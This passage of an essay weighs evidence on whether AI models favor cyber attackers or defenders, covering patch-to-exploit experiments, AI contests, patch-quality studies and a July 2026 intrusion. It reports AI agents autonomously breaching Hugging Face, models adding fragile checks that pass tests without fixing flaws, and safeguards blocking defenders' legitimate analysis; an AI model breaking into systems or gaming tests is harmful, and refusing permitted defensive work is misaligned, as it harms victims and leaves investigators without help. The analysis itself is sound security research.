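Mosk then used two catalogs of known attacks to count how many of the disclosed flaws attackers had exploited. For this count, the 26 non-Chinese firms are often the better comparison, because attacks on Chinese products are usually discovered much later. The median delay between disclosure and the first evidence of an attack was 175 days for Chinese firms, while for the Glasswing firms the evidence typically existed by the day of disclosure.

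| Outcome for the Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
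| Number exploited within three months | No estimate | No significant change |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk calls this *dilution*. By his figures, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month from January 2024 to March 2026, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9 percent. If disclosures rose by two thirds and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to about 1.1 percent.

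Such a fall is almost automatic because of how flaws are discovered. Many zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack, but models can find flaws by reading code. Adding hundreds of flaws found this way to the record lowers the share that attackers were already using, even if no attack has been stopped.

If defenders were preventing attacks by fixing flaws first, the number of zero-days should fall. Mosk found no fall, but it may be too early to see one. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month between them, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. Mosk's counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. He treats even the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established" because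 his data include only thirteen firms with access.

The results so far therefore don't show whether defenders removed flaws that attackers would have found in 2027, or whether Rescorla was right that defenders mostly fix flaws that attackers would not have found.

A standard forecasting system rated the extra flaws as just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. When Mosk compared the firms with the 26 non-Chinese ones, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures. He suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best return. If so, the number of attacks stayed steady partly because attackers are short of skilled labor, and AI could ease that shortage once they have comparable models.

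Mosk's study can't settle the argument about equal access, mainly because attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so he measured the effect of a head start. He writes that once attackers get comparable models, the outcome will depend on the two sides' relative capabilities. He also counted only disclosed flaws, while Anthropic's partners had found thousands more that they had not yet disclosed. He could not observe whether users installed the fixes. His dates show when attacks became publicly known, not when they began, and some of the people who detect attacks work for the Glasswing firms.

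### The same model on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing equal access by entering AI agents in attack/defense contests on Hack The Box, an online training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with planted flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All four agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

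The defending agent had the administrator password for its machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. The contest thus kept the defender's advantage in access but removed its head start, because the machines were already running and exposed when the search began. The platform also deducted points if a machine's services were not working, so a defender could not win simply by switching everything off.

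The experiment comprised 23 matches, which gives 46 results for each role.

| Measure of success | Teams out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixes at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixes a flaw and keeps services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and the attacker never gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers by the loosest measure, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared when defenders also had to keep the services running. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When defenders also had to keep the attacker out for the whole match, they succeeded about half as often as attackers, but there were so few matches that this difference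 could be due to chance.

None of the three defensive measures is quite fair. Under the loosest, a defender succeeds by fixing one flaw, even if the attacker gets in through another. Under the strictest, a defender that fixed nothing is unsuccessful, even when nobody broke in. Attackers entered only 13 of the 46 machines, and in six matches neither defender noticed a flaw and neither attacker got in. Judged by break-ins alone, the defenders did well, but largely because the attackers were weak or ran out of time. Balassone and colleagues note that attacks with several stages often could not finish in 15 minutes.

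The researchers reasonably conclude that attackers do not have an inevitable advantage, but the results do not show that the two sides are equal. On the strictest measure, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 4 percentage points for defenders to a lead of about 30 for attackers. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The model dates from May 2025, almost a year before Mythos Preview. Two of the lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the experiment.

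Later tests haven't produced a clear winner either. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European product-security law, describes the contest result as "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway". In newer experiments it cites, defending agents prepared a system, monitored it and responded in real time, and attackers succeeded between 0 and 55 percent of the time, depending on the setup. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports an October study in which AI agents exploited or repaired software in five test environments. The side that did better varied with the environment, the AI system and the type of flaw. This fits Lohn's doubt that the field has a single offense-defense balance.

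### Firefox at Pwn2Own

At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, researchers win money if they successfully attack named products on stage. Contestants in May 2026 had working exploits for real software. A fix that arrives before a contestant's turn can make months of work useless.

Six teams had registered Firefox exploits for the Berlin contest. While evaluating GPT-5.5, OpenAI's safety team found a flaw in the part of Firefox that runs WebAssembly, a format for fast programs on web pages. Mozilla released a fix two days before the contest, and according to OpenAI, this led five of the six teams to withdraw. Nobody demonstrated a working Firefox exploit at the event.

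OpenAI's find may not have caused the withdrawals. Mozilla's security advisory (2026) lists five high-impact flaws fixed in that update, one reported by OpenAI and four by a researcher known as ggwhyp. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that ggwhyp had hoped to compete with a complete attack on Firefox but was turned away, and then reported the flaws to Mozilla. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told the site that the fix for ggwhyp's bug had eliminated the other entries. The contest's records are consistent with the number of withdrawals but do not show which fix caused them. The schedule in Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), published the day after the fix, listed only three Firefox attempts. Two of those teams withdrew on the first day, and the third could not get its exploit to work in time.

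On either account, a single update seems to have disarmed several independent teams. This supports the assumption in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model that defenders can act as one. It also suggests that the teams were relying on the same few flaws, an overlap that helps defenders.

The Firefox case is less encouraging about whether defenders find flaws first. Mozilla had recently searched the browser with Mythos Preview and fixed what it called an unprecedented number of hidden bugs. Six outside teams still registered exploits for the contest, and people outside Mozilla reported all five flaws in the May update. Mozilla got the reports in time and knew of no attacks using the flaws. But the contestants had to name their target in advance and wait for their turn on stage. A criminal could have used the same exploit weeks earlier or targeted another browser.

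AI had also increased the number of people looking for flaws. Childs told Security Point Break that submissions to the Zero Day Initiative had risen 450 percent in a year because researchers were using AI tools, and that nearly 100 contest entries had arrived in the last three days of registration. Many of them were evidently finding the same flaws. In the official results for the first two days, Childs lists 28 successful demonstrations, seven of which relied at least partly on flaws that someone had already reported or used.

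In at least two of those seven cases, the company already knew about the flaw, but the exploit still worked on stage. Those two were attacks on AI coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

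## Do fixes reach users before attacks do?

The attacks on Codex and Claude Code showed that knowing about a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. So the argument for defenders also needs premise 3, that defenders get fixes installed before attackers use the flaws. If repair is too slow, better searching on both sides keeps helping attackers.

### The five stages of repair

A repair goes through five stages. Someone confirms that a reported flaw is real, programmers write a patch, and testers check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. The maker then releases an update, and users install it.

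AI can do much of the early work on a fix. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 found a memory error in Firefox's JavaScript engine after twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced the error in the latest version of Firefox, and two colleagues checked it again. The team then sent Mozilla a report with a patch Claude had written. Mozilla still had to review, test and ship the fix.

The stage at which outsiders can learn of a flaw depends on how the maker works.

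| Stage | What outsiders can see of a Firefox fix | What outsiders can see of a Windows fix |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Nothing, unless word gets out | Nothing, unless word gets out |
| Write the patch | The changed code, without an explanation | Usually nothing |
| Test the patch | The changed code | Usually nothing |
| Release the update | The update and an advisory | The update and a short advisory |
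| Install the update | The same, while some machines still lack the fix | The same, while some machines still lack the fix |

Mozilla keeps its reports of serious flaws private, but Firefox is open source, so a fix appears in the public code before the update ships. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so outsiders usually first see a fix when the update comes out, on the second Tuesday of the month. The patch gap therefore starts at release for Windows and earlier for Firefox.

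A fix helps attackers because it narrows their search. By comparing the code before and after a fix, they can learn that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, whereas finding an unknown flaw means searching a whole program that may not contain one. For example, a patch that added the missing check to OpenBSD's acknowledgement code would let any careful reader see that earlier versions lacked it.

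*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large part of the real harm from hacking to *N-days*, which are publicly disclosed flaws that some machines still have. Working backward from a fix to an attack used to be slow and took rare skills. The paper gives the example of the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

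AI speeds up the attacker's work more easily than it speeds up the installation of fixes. An attacker can let a model try an exploit hundreds of times on a private machine and lose nothing when it fails, and one working exploit can be used against many machines that lack the update. Fixes must be installed on millions of machines with different owners, who may have to restart them, wait for a quiet night or first test whether the update disrupts their work. A developer argued on the blog jyn.dev in September 2026 that frontier models can find and fix flaws quickly enough, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes". Equal access does not remove this difference, because a model can do most of the attacker's remaining work but little of the defender's.

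### Exploits from Firefox's public fixes

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how quickly models can turn a fix into an exploit. They chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. Even so, the median time between publishing a fix and releasing it was 19 days for the 18 fixes in the study.

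Given those 18 fixes, Claude Mythos Preview produced eight different working exploits in about 12 hours. The first took just under an hour, and Mozilla shipped the fix for that bug 18 days after publishing it. Claude Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, produced two exploits. The task was easier than a real attack because the researchers had picked out the security fixes for the models and tested only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser's defenses.

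In October 2026, Epoch AI published an experiment without those simplifications. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They used GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August as an open-weight model that anyone can download. KIberblick reports that they gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that the release did not yet contain. It then worked without help, deciding which of the many code changes concerned security and which flaws to use.

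To succeed, GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

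The low price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would also have to pay for some of this, but only once.

The public fixes alone were also not enough, because every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Because the six successes all relied on that flaw, they are not independent results, and the same method may fail more often against later versions until someone finds a replacement. The team spent around another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, all of which failed. Ament and colleagues take little comfort from this, because attacks with better instructions or a stronger open-weight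 model might succeed.

None of the companies that provided access to GLM 5.3 blocked the work. The researchers had presented it as a security exercise, but nothing else distinguished them from real attackers. Checks by these companies would be easy to avoid anyway, because people can run the model on their own machines.

#### Would faster releases be enough?

Mozilla has already moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Chrome now updates weekly too. The six Firefox versions in Epoch's experiment were current for a little under a week on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had four or five days to use the exploit before the next version arrived.

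The attacker could start on release day because each new version was missing some fixes that were already public. Frequent releases help less if a fix has to wait through several of them. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend moving fixes from test versions into the main release sooner and keeping them private until they are ready to ship. They also advise makers not to patch several flaws at once if attackers could combine those flaws.

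Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, which rely on outsiders to review and test their code. It also protects users only until the fix is released. Xiao and colleagues gave models 21 fixes for the core of Windows, in compiled form, together with Microsoft's short public descriptions. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours and turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. To use any of the 21 flaws, an attacker would first need an account on the machine.

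Microsoft's Autopatch service installs updates for companies. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's machines, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of the machines had received the update.

Companies that can't install every patch at once also need to know which ones are urgent, and AI may make the existing guidance unreliable. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the machine with one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change.

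#### When the fix is still secret

Flaws may be harder to keep secret until a fix is released than they used to be. The developer whose report Schneier passed on in September used his own AI agents to find an exploit after learning only roughly what the flaw was about. The programmer Simon Willison commented that finding exploits this quickly seems incompatible with *embargoes*, agreements among open-source developers to keep quiet about a flaw until a fix is ready. An embargo has to include everyone who prepares the fix, and any of them can accidentally reveal something about the flaw.

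Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD suggests why a hint helps so much. They spent nearly all the money on runs that missed the 27-year-old flaw, and someone who had heard which part of the system contained it could have skipped most of those runs. Still, the report about rumors comes from a single developer. According to a reader of Schneier's blog, that developer maintains the compiler for the programming language OCaml, so he may have needed less of a hint than someone else would.

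### Attackers who work from patches

Criminals have begun to automate the same work. In September 2026, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that this had changed. Google's researchers had found an unprotected server hosting a system called exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the system used several AI models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote and ran an exploit without human direction.

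The server also held data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had broken into. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that some AI-written exploits did not work, and that autonomous tools often left traces that security teams could recognize. The discovery shows that attackers use such a system, but not that it works as well as GLM 5.3 did for Epoch.

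In late August, attackers were already using two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software as zero-days. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used AI models to produce working exploits within a day. Three days later, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organizations. The security firm GreyNoise, which tracked the campaign, believes those attackers had used AI models too. In one case, they took control of a victim's whole network within minutes of first getting in, according to Riley. An organization that installed the update within a week, which many would consider quick, could have been too late.

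Google's analysts think attackers may gain more from using AI to study patched flaws than to hunt for new ones, because a patch limits how much they have to study. If so, defenders who find and fix more flaws also give attackers more leads to use against people who update slowly. Mosk's count of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms does not show this happening on a large scale yet, but it covers a period when attackers did not have Mythos Preview.

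### Can AI write the patches?

Defenders could make up some of the lost time if AI wrote good patches as quickly as it writes exploits. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press in November that AI is not yet quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Success is easier to recognize with an exploit, which either works or doesn't, and one success is enough. A patch has to block every way of using the flaw, including ways nobody has tried, and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

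The best-known test is *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, which the password-manager company 1Password published in August 2026. It covered six serious flaws that became public between late March and mid-May, recently enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The flaws affected Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, Google's coding tool Gemini CLI and two packages for building business software. The makers' own patches were all complicated, with changes in several places.

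ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote a total of 6,080 patches. In some attempts the model had a single try, in some it could check its work with a testing tool and revise it, and in some it could explore freely. The instructions also varied, and some contained incomplete or wrong information, as real bug reports do. Mierczuk and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models graded each patch, and the researchers averaged the grades. They excluded attempts in which the model had tried to look up the official fix.

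By this standard, 26.0 percent of the patches succeeded. Another 53.9 percent left the flaw at least partly open, introduced a new one, or did both (Tarre, 2026, *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*). The remaining fifth or so apparently closed the flaw but changed the program's behavior. Models often repaired only some of the affected code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but did not address the cause.

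The security firm Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September, which Wheeler summarizes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The firm objected that some of the instructions told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the models ran at their default settings instead of the highest level of reasoning. When Trail of Bits reanalyzed the data, it found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research on the subject.

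The critics have connections too. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper uses two patches from that project as an example of what goes wrong. Hussain and the paper's researchers used to work at Trail of Bits.

The figures of 26 and 86 percent are compatible because they measure different things. A patch can block one exploit and leave another route open. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, describes research from October that also found that an AI-written patch can stop a program from crashing without removing the flaw, and that benchmark scores often miss the difference. So 86 percent overstates the success rate. But the 26 percent average includes attempts with deliberately bad instructions and covers six flaws chosen because they were hard to fix, so a careful team with ordinary flaws should do better.

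An incomplete patch can be worse than none, because publishing it shows attackers where the flaw is, while users who have installed it believe they are safe. Attackers can then use the same models as defenders to look for ways to exploit the flaw that the patch doesn't block.

Experts who check the models' work get better results. By June 2026, Trail of Bits engineers using OpenAI's models had found hundreds of security issues in 19 open-source projects and merged dozens of patches, while many other fixes awaited coordinated disclosure. The engineers reviewed every issue by hand before reporting it because the models still produced many false positives. This is good evidence that AI can speed up repair, but Trail of Bits had assigned its entire security research staff to the effort, and few software projects could do the same.

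The need for review may also limit how much AI can speed up repair. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that someone who understands a complicated flaw well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a correct one. If so, AI saves little time on these flaws until people trust it enough to skip the review. For simple flaws, checking a patch is quicker than writing one, so AI saves time even with review.

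### The cost of hurrying

A correct patch can still cause problems when people install it. A series of outages in November 2026 made this risk more visible, though most have no known connection with security patches. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, collects the explanations for the outages.

| Organization | Date | What went wrong, according to officials or the company |
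|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 11 | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration | November 13 | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| Apple | November 17 | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patching |

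Only the NSA's outage has a public link to flaws that AI helped to find. In October, AI helped uncover widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after the patching. The agency spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance", which doesn't sound rushed. The two accounts can both be true, but they don't establish whether haste caused the outage.

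Microsoft did not explain what its network fix was for, and it said AI had played no part in the outage. The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that the PHP repairs led to some limited outages and delays.

Even without more evidence from November, faster exploits should make outages more common, because companies have less time to test updates safely before installing them. Suppose that a break-in and an outage would cost a company the same amount, and that a week of testing lowers the chance of an outage from 2 percent to 1 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 1 percent. When attackers needed a month to build an exploit, it usually was. If they need two days, the company may do better to install the update at once and accept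 the higher risk of an outage. Better AI could also lower that risk by testing updates faster, as Schneier hoped in April.

### Machines that miss the updates

Automatic updates can shorten the last stage. Firefox users need only restart the browser, and Microsoft can apply some Windows patches without any restart. But a faulty automatic update can break many machines at once, so software makers often send updates to a small group first and to everyone else over the following days or weeks. Users who get the update later are safer from a faulty one, but until then they stay exposed to attackers who have already studied the fix.

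Xiao and colleagues list industrial control systems, medical devices and the many household and office devices that connect to the internet as equipment that can't rely on automatic updates. Some of these can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods. Others run software that only the manufacturer can change, or are guaranteed to run without interruption. These devices have always suffered most from published flaws. Attackers used to ignore many of those flaws because writing an exploit took too much expert work, but that protection disappears as exploits become easier to write.

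Owners can protect some of this equipment without changing its software. One of the OCaml developer's proposals, according to the reader of Schneier's blog, was "virtual patching", in which a network service blocks known attacks before they reach the vulnerable software. This works only for traffic that passes through the service, and someone still has to write the filter before attacks begin. Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws by moving critical software to programming languages that prevent memory errors. That would help future devices, but a hospital may keep using its current ones for many years.

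## Do defenders have more resources, and equal access in practice?

The argument for defenders depends on their being able to outspend attackers (premise 4) and having equally capable AI (premise 1). Mozilla fits that description fairly well, but most organizations are closer to a hospital that can't replace its old devices.

### Three meanings of "more resources"

People who say defenders have more resources may mean that defenders spend more in total, spend more per target, or get more from each dollar.

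Defenders probably spend more in total than attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a forecast that cyberdefense spending would reach $213 billion in 2025. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) asks whether AI that made both cyberattacks and cyberdefense cheaper would help defenders more because they spend more. He leaves the question open, because attackers might use their savings to attack more often. Even then, the result might be more stolen data but fewer or shorter shutdowns of critical systems.

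Defenders can spend more than attackers in total and still be outspent at a single target. If a million organizations split $213 billion equally, each would have $213,000. A criminal group that spent $1 million attacking one of them would outspend it almost five to one. Real budgets are far from equal.

Defenders get the most from each dollar when many people use the same program. One fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. CNAS adds that defenders can pool what they learn about attacks and the data they use to train their tools, while attackers often can't because they have to work in secret.

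Attackers also save money because they need only one way in. Someone who wants a company's customer records might get them through a flaw in the mail server, a stolen password or a supplier's account. The company has to protect all three, and the money it spends securing the mail server does nothing to stop an attacker who has the password.

### The cost of covering everything

Traditional security software may be expensive to write, but it costs almost nothing to run, so defenders can use it everywhere. Frontier AI costs money each time it runs, which CNAS argues could take away one of the main benefits defenders get from automation. If the best results require a lot of computing, a defender's bill grows with the amount of software it has to check, while an attacker can pay to search one small part equally well.

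Suppose a company uses 1,000 software components, and a thorough AI scan of each costs $1,000. The company would pay $1 million to scan them all. An attacker who scans only the ten most promising components would pay $10,000, a hundredth as much.

Now suppose 10,000 organizations use the same 1,000 components and split the cost of one scan, so each pays $100. In general, each organization pays less than the attacker once the number of organizations exceeds the number of components divided by the number the attacker scans. Here the attacker scans 10 of the 1,000 components, so the break-even point is 100 organizations.

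| Who scans what | Total cost | Cost per organization |
|---|---|---|
| One company scans 1,000 components alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10,000 organizations share that scan | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| One organization scans 50 components that only it uses | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| An attacker scans ten components | $10,000 | |

Sharing makes a full scan affordable, but the scan still costs more than the attack. The defenders together pay $1 million, while an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared component can use it against all 10,000 organizations at a cost of $1 per victim. Sharing works if somebody organizes the scan, the scan finds the flaws attackers would find, and users install the fixes.

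Sharing also can't help with software that only one organization uses. Suppose each of the 10,000 organizations has 50 components of its own. These make up less than 5 percent of its components, but scanning them costs $50,000, compared with $100 for its share of everything else. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that customers of well-defended companies such as Apple and Google benefit from those companies' spending, but often have enough homegrown software and custom equipment that they need to invest in defense themselves.

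The problem CNAS describes gets worse if attackers search more deeply. AI models often do better when they run for longer, and CNAS reports steady gains even after hours of work. In the example, an attacker with $1 million could spend $100,000 on each of the ten components. Searching all 1,000 components as deeply would cost defenders $100 million, or $10,000 for each of the 10,000 organizations.

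Falling prices make the full scan easier to afford, as Holley of Mozilla argues, even though the ratio stays the same. CNAS says that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. But labs still charge high prices for their newest models, and an attacker can use the newest model on ten components while the defender relies on last year's for the rest.

Whether last year's model is good enough depends on how many flaws it leaves unfound. Holley believes the number of flaws is limited, while CNAS thinks complex software has so many that stronger tools will keep finding more. CNAS also says its cost argument applies mainly to determined, well-funded attackers, and that its importance depends on how much future tools gain from extra computing. CNAS gives more space to how AI could favor attackers because the consequences would be serious, "not necessarily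 because the evidence for it is stronger".

### Failed attempts and false alarms

The same AI tool can be good enough for an attacker and too unreliable for a defender. Suppose a defensive tool makes 1,000 changes to a company's systems and gets 1 percent of them wrong. The company has ten faults to find and repair, any of which could halt its operations. An attack tool that fails 99 percent of the time still produces ten break-ins in 1,000 attempts.

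*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* lists this difference in the consequences of failure as one of three asymmetries that favor attackers. The second is that repair takes more time and labor than attack. The paper cites an average of 471 days for hospitals to install fixes. The third is that attackers care most about scale, which AI provides, while defenders care most about reliability, which AI often lacks. An attack that fails against one organization may work against the next.

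Defenders' spending can also help attackers directly. The paper lists defensive tools that attackers can reuse, including ones that find flaws, work out what a compiled program does, or test a company's network by trying to break in. Part of a larger defense budget therefore pays for research that both sides can use.

The security company Irregular, which tests AI models on attack tasks, is more concerned with the number of attacks. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* says that most defenses rely on *attacker scarcity*, the assumption that few people can carry out sophisticated attacks and that those people are busy. A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert attack today, even if its defenses are poor, because experts have more valuable targets. If AI can do the experts' work, attackers can target small companies as well as the more valuable ones.

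More attacks also create more work for defenders, even when the attacks fail. Security teams have to sort through the alerts and investigate the serious ones, and Irregular expects teams that depend on human analysts to fall behind. *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* warns that organizations with little money may then give up some protections, which would make attacking them more profitable.

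Neither source concludes that attackers must win. Large organizations have far more computing power and expertise than most individual attackers, and AI can help them maintain proven protections across many systems. Irregular thinks the contest favors whichever side accumulates lasting improvements, because each layer of defense lowers the return on further attacks.

### Defenders control the ground

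Exploiting a flaw is usually only the first step in an attack. To steal records or shut down a factory, an attacker typically has to move from the first machine to others, gain more privileges and reach the target before anyone responds. All of this happens on computers and networks that the defender designed and can watch.

Lohn thinks defenders can use this control to gain more from AI than attackers do. They can slow down suspicious connections, or require a person to confirm before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. Similarly, an AI agent that could guess a thousand passwords a second gains nothing from its speed if the system locks the account after five wrong guesses. Defenders can also run powerful models on large servers. An attacker inside the network may have to use a smaller model on the captured machine or exchange data with a model elsewhere, and that traffic can trigger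 an alarm.

Detection matters most against an attacker who can make many attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt to reach a customer database from the first machine has a 1 percent chance of success. An attacker who can try 500 times without being detected has about a 99 percent chance of reaching it. If each attempt also has a 4 percent chance of alerting the defender, who then throws the attacker out and closes the way in, the attacker's chance of reaching the database first falls to about 20 percent, no matter how many more attempts the AI could make.

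Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, thinks AI will give defenders a lasting advantage. In *Deception and Detection* (2026), he argues that AI is bad at the creative deception attackers need and good at the pattern recognition defenders need. In *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he expects attackers to do well for a while against organizations slow to adopt AI, and large, capable organizations to then become even harder to attack than they are now. He also suggests exploiting the weaknesses of AI attackers with false information, traps and pointless tasks that use up their computing budget.

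Maschmeyer's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an AI agent system uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run the attacker's code. The agent system then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal groups of machines. Hugging Face's AI tools for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. Maschmeyer argues that the attacker gave itself away by taking 17,600 actions in four days, far more than a careful human would.

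The incident supports his point about detection, but he exaggerates when he says Hugging Face noticed "almost instantly". The agents had four days, long enough to get into internal datasets and obtain credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker moved between systems over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. The attack also fits poorly with the claim that AI lacks creativity. OpenAI (2026), whose models were responsible, reports that the models found previously unknown flaws and combined them with stolen credentials.

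Most of the agents' actions failed. In a commentary for SC Media, the security executive David Mytton writes that the agents could keep going after thousands of dead ends, and that the weaknesses they used were ordinary, such as credentials that stayed valid for too long and gave access to too much. Better separation between systems and narrower privileges might therefore have limited the damage even if Hugging Face had missed the original flaws.

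Some researchers doubt that layered defense will keep working. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an article in which Lohn himself warns that it could break down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale. CNAS points out that defenders often catch intruders by spotting the messages they send out of the network, and that an AI able to work alone inside the network would need to send fewer. It also warns that attackers could trick an automated defense into locking out the organization's own staff. Many organizations don't have enough people to set up and maintain these protections.

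### Organizations on the trailing edge

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides companies into two groups. *Leading-edge organizations*, such as the largest technology companies, treat security as essential and can afford new methods and adopt them quickly. *Trailing-edge organizations* rely heavily on old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to follow even established advice. The paper places most companies nearer the second group. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

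Spending little on security can make sense if attackers are unlikely to come. Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking into a small firm takes $20,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $5,000 on average. Attackers who want money would not bother, so the firm is fairly safe even with weak defenses. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,500, and the firm loses this protection. The paper argues that high costs have protected many firms in this way, along with a shortage of skilled attackers and the risk of arrest.

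Firms could respond by spending more, but according to the paper, many will probably do so only after a damaging attack. Firms also rarely have to pay for all the harm a breach does to their customers, so even one that understands the risk may spend too little.

For these organizations, it hardly matters whether the best AI model is available to everyone. A firm gains little from a list of its security flaws if it has no one to fix them, while an attacker can use the same list at once. Murphy and Stone, who wrote the paper, therefore object to applying models of the offense-defense balance to such firms, because those models assume that defenders understand the risk and invest early enough to counter it.

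### When the model refuses

Hugging Face had the staff and the motive to use AI, but it could not use the models it wanted. After detecting a break-in, its security team tried to analyze the attack with frontier models hosted by other companies, which required sending the models large amounts of real attack code and commands. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so they blocked the requests.

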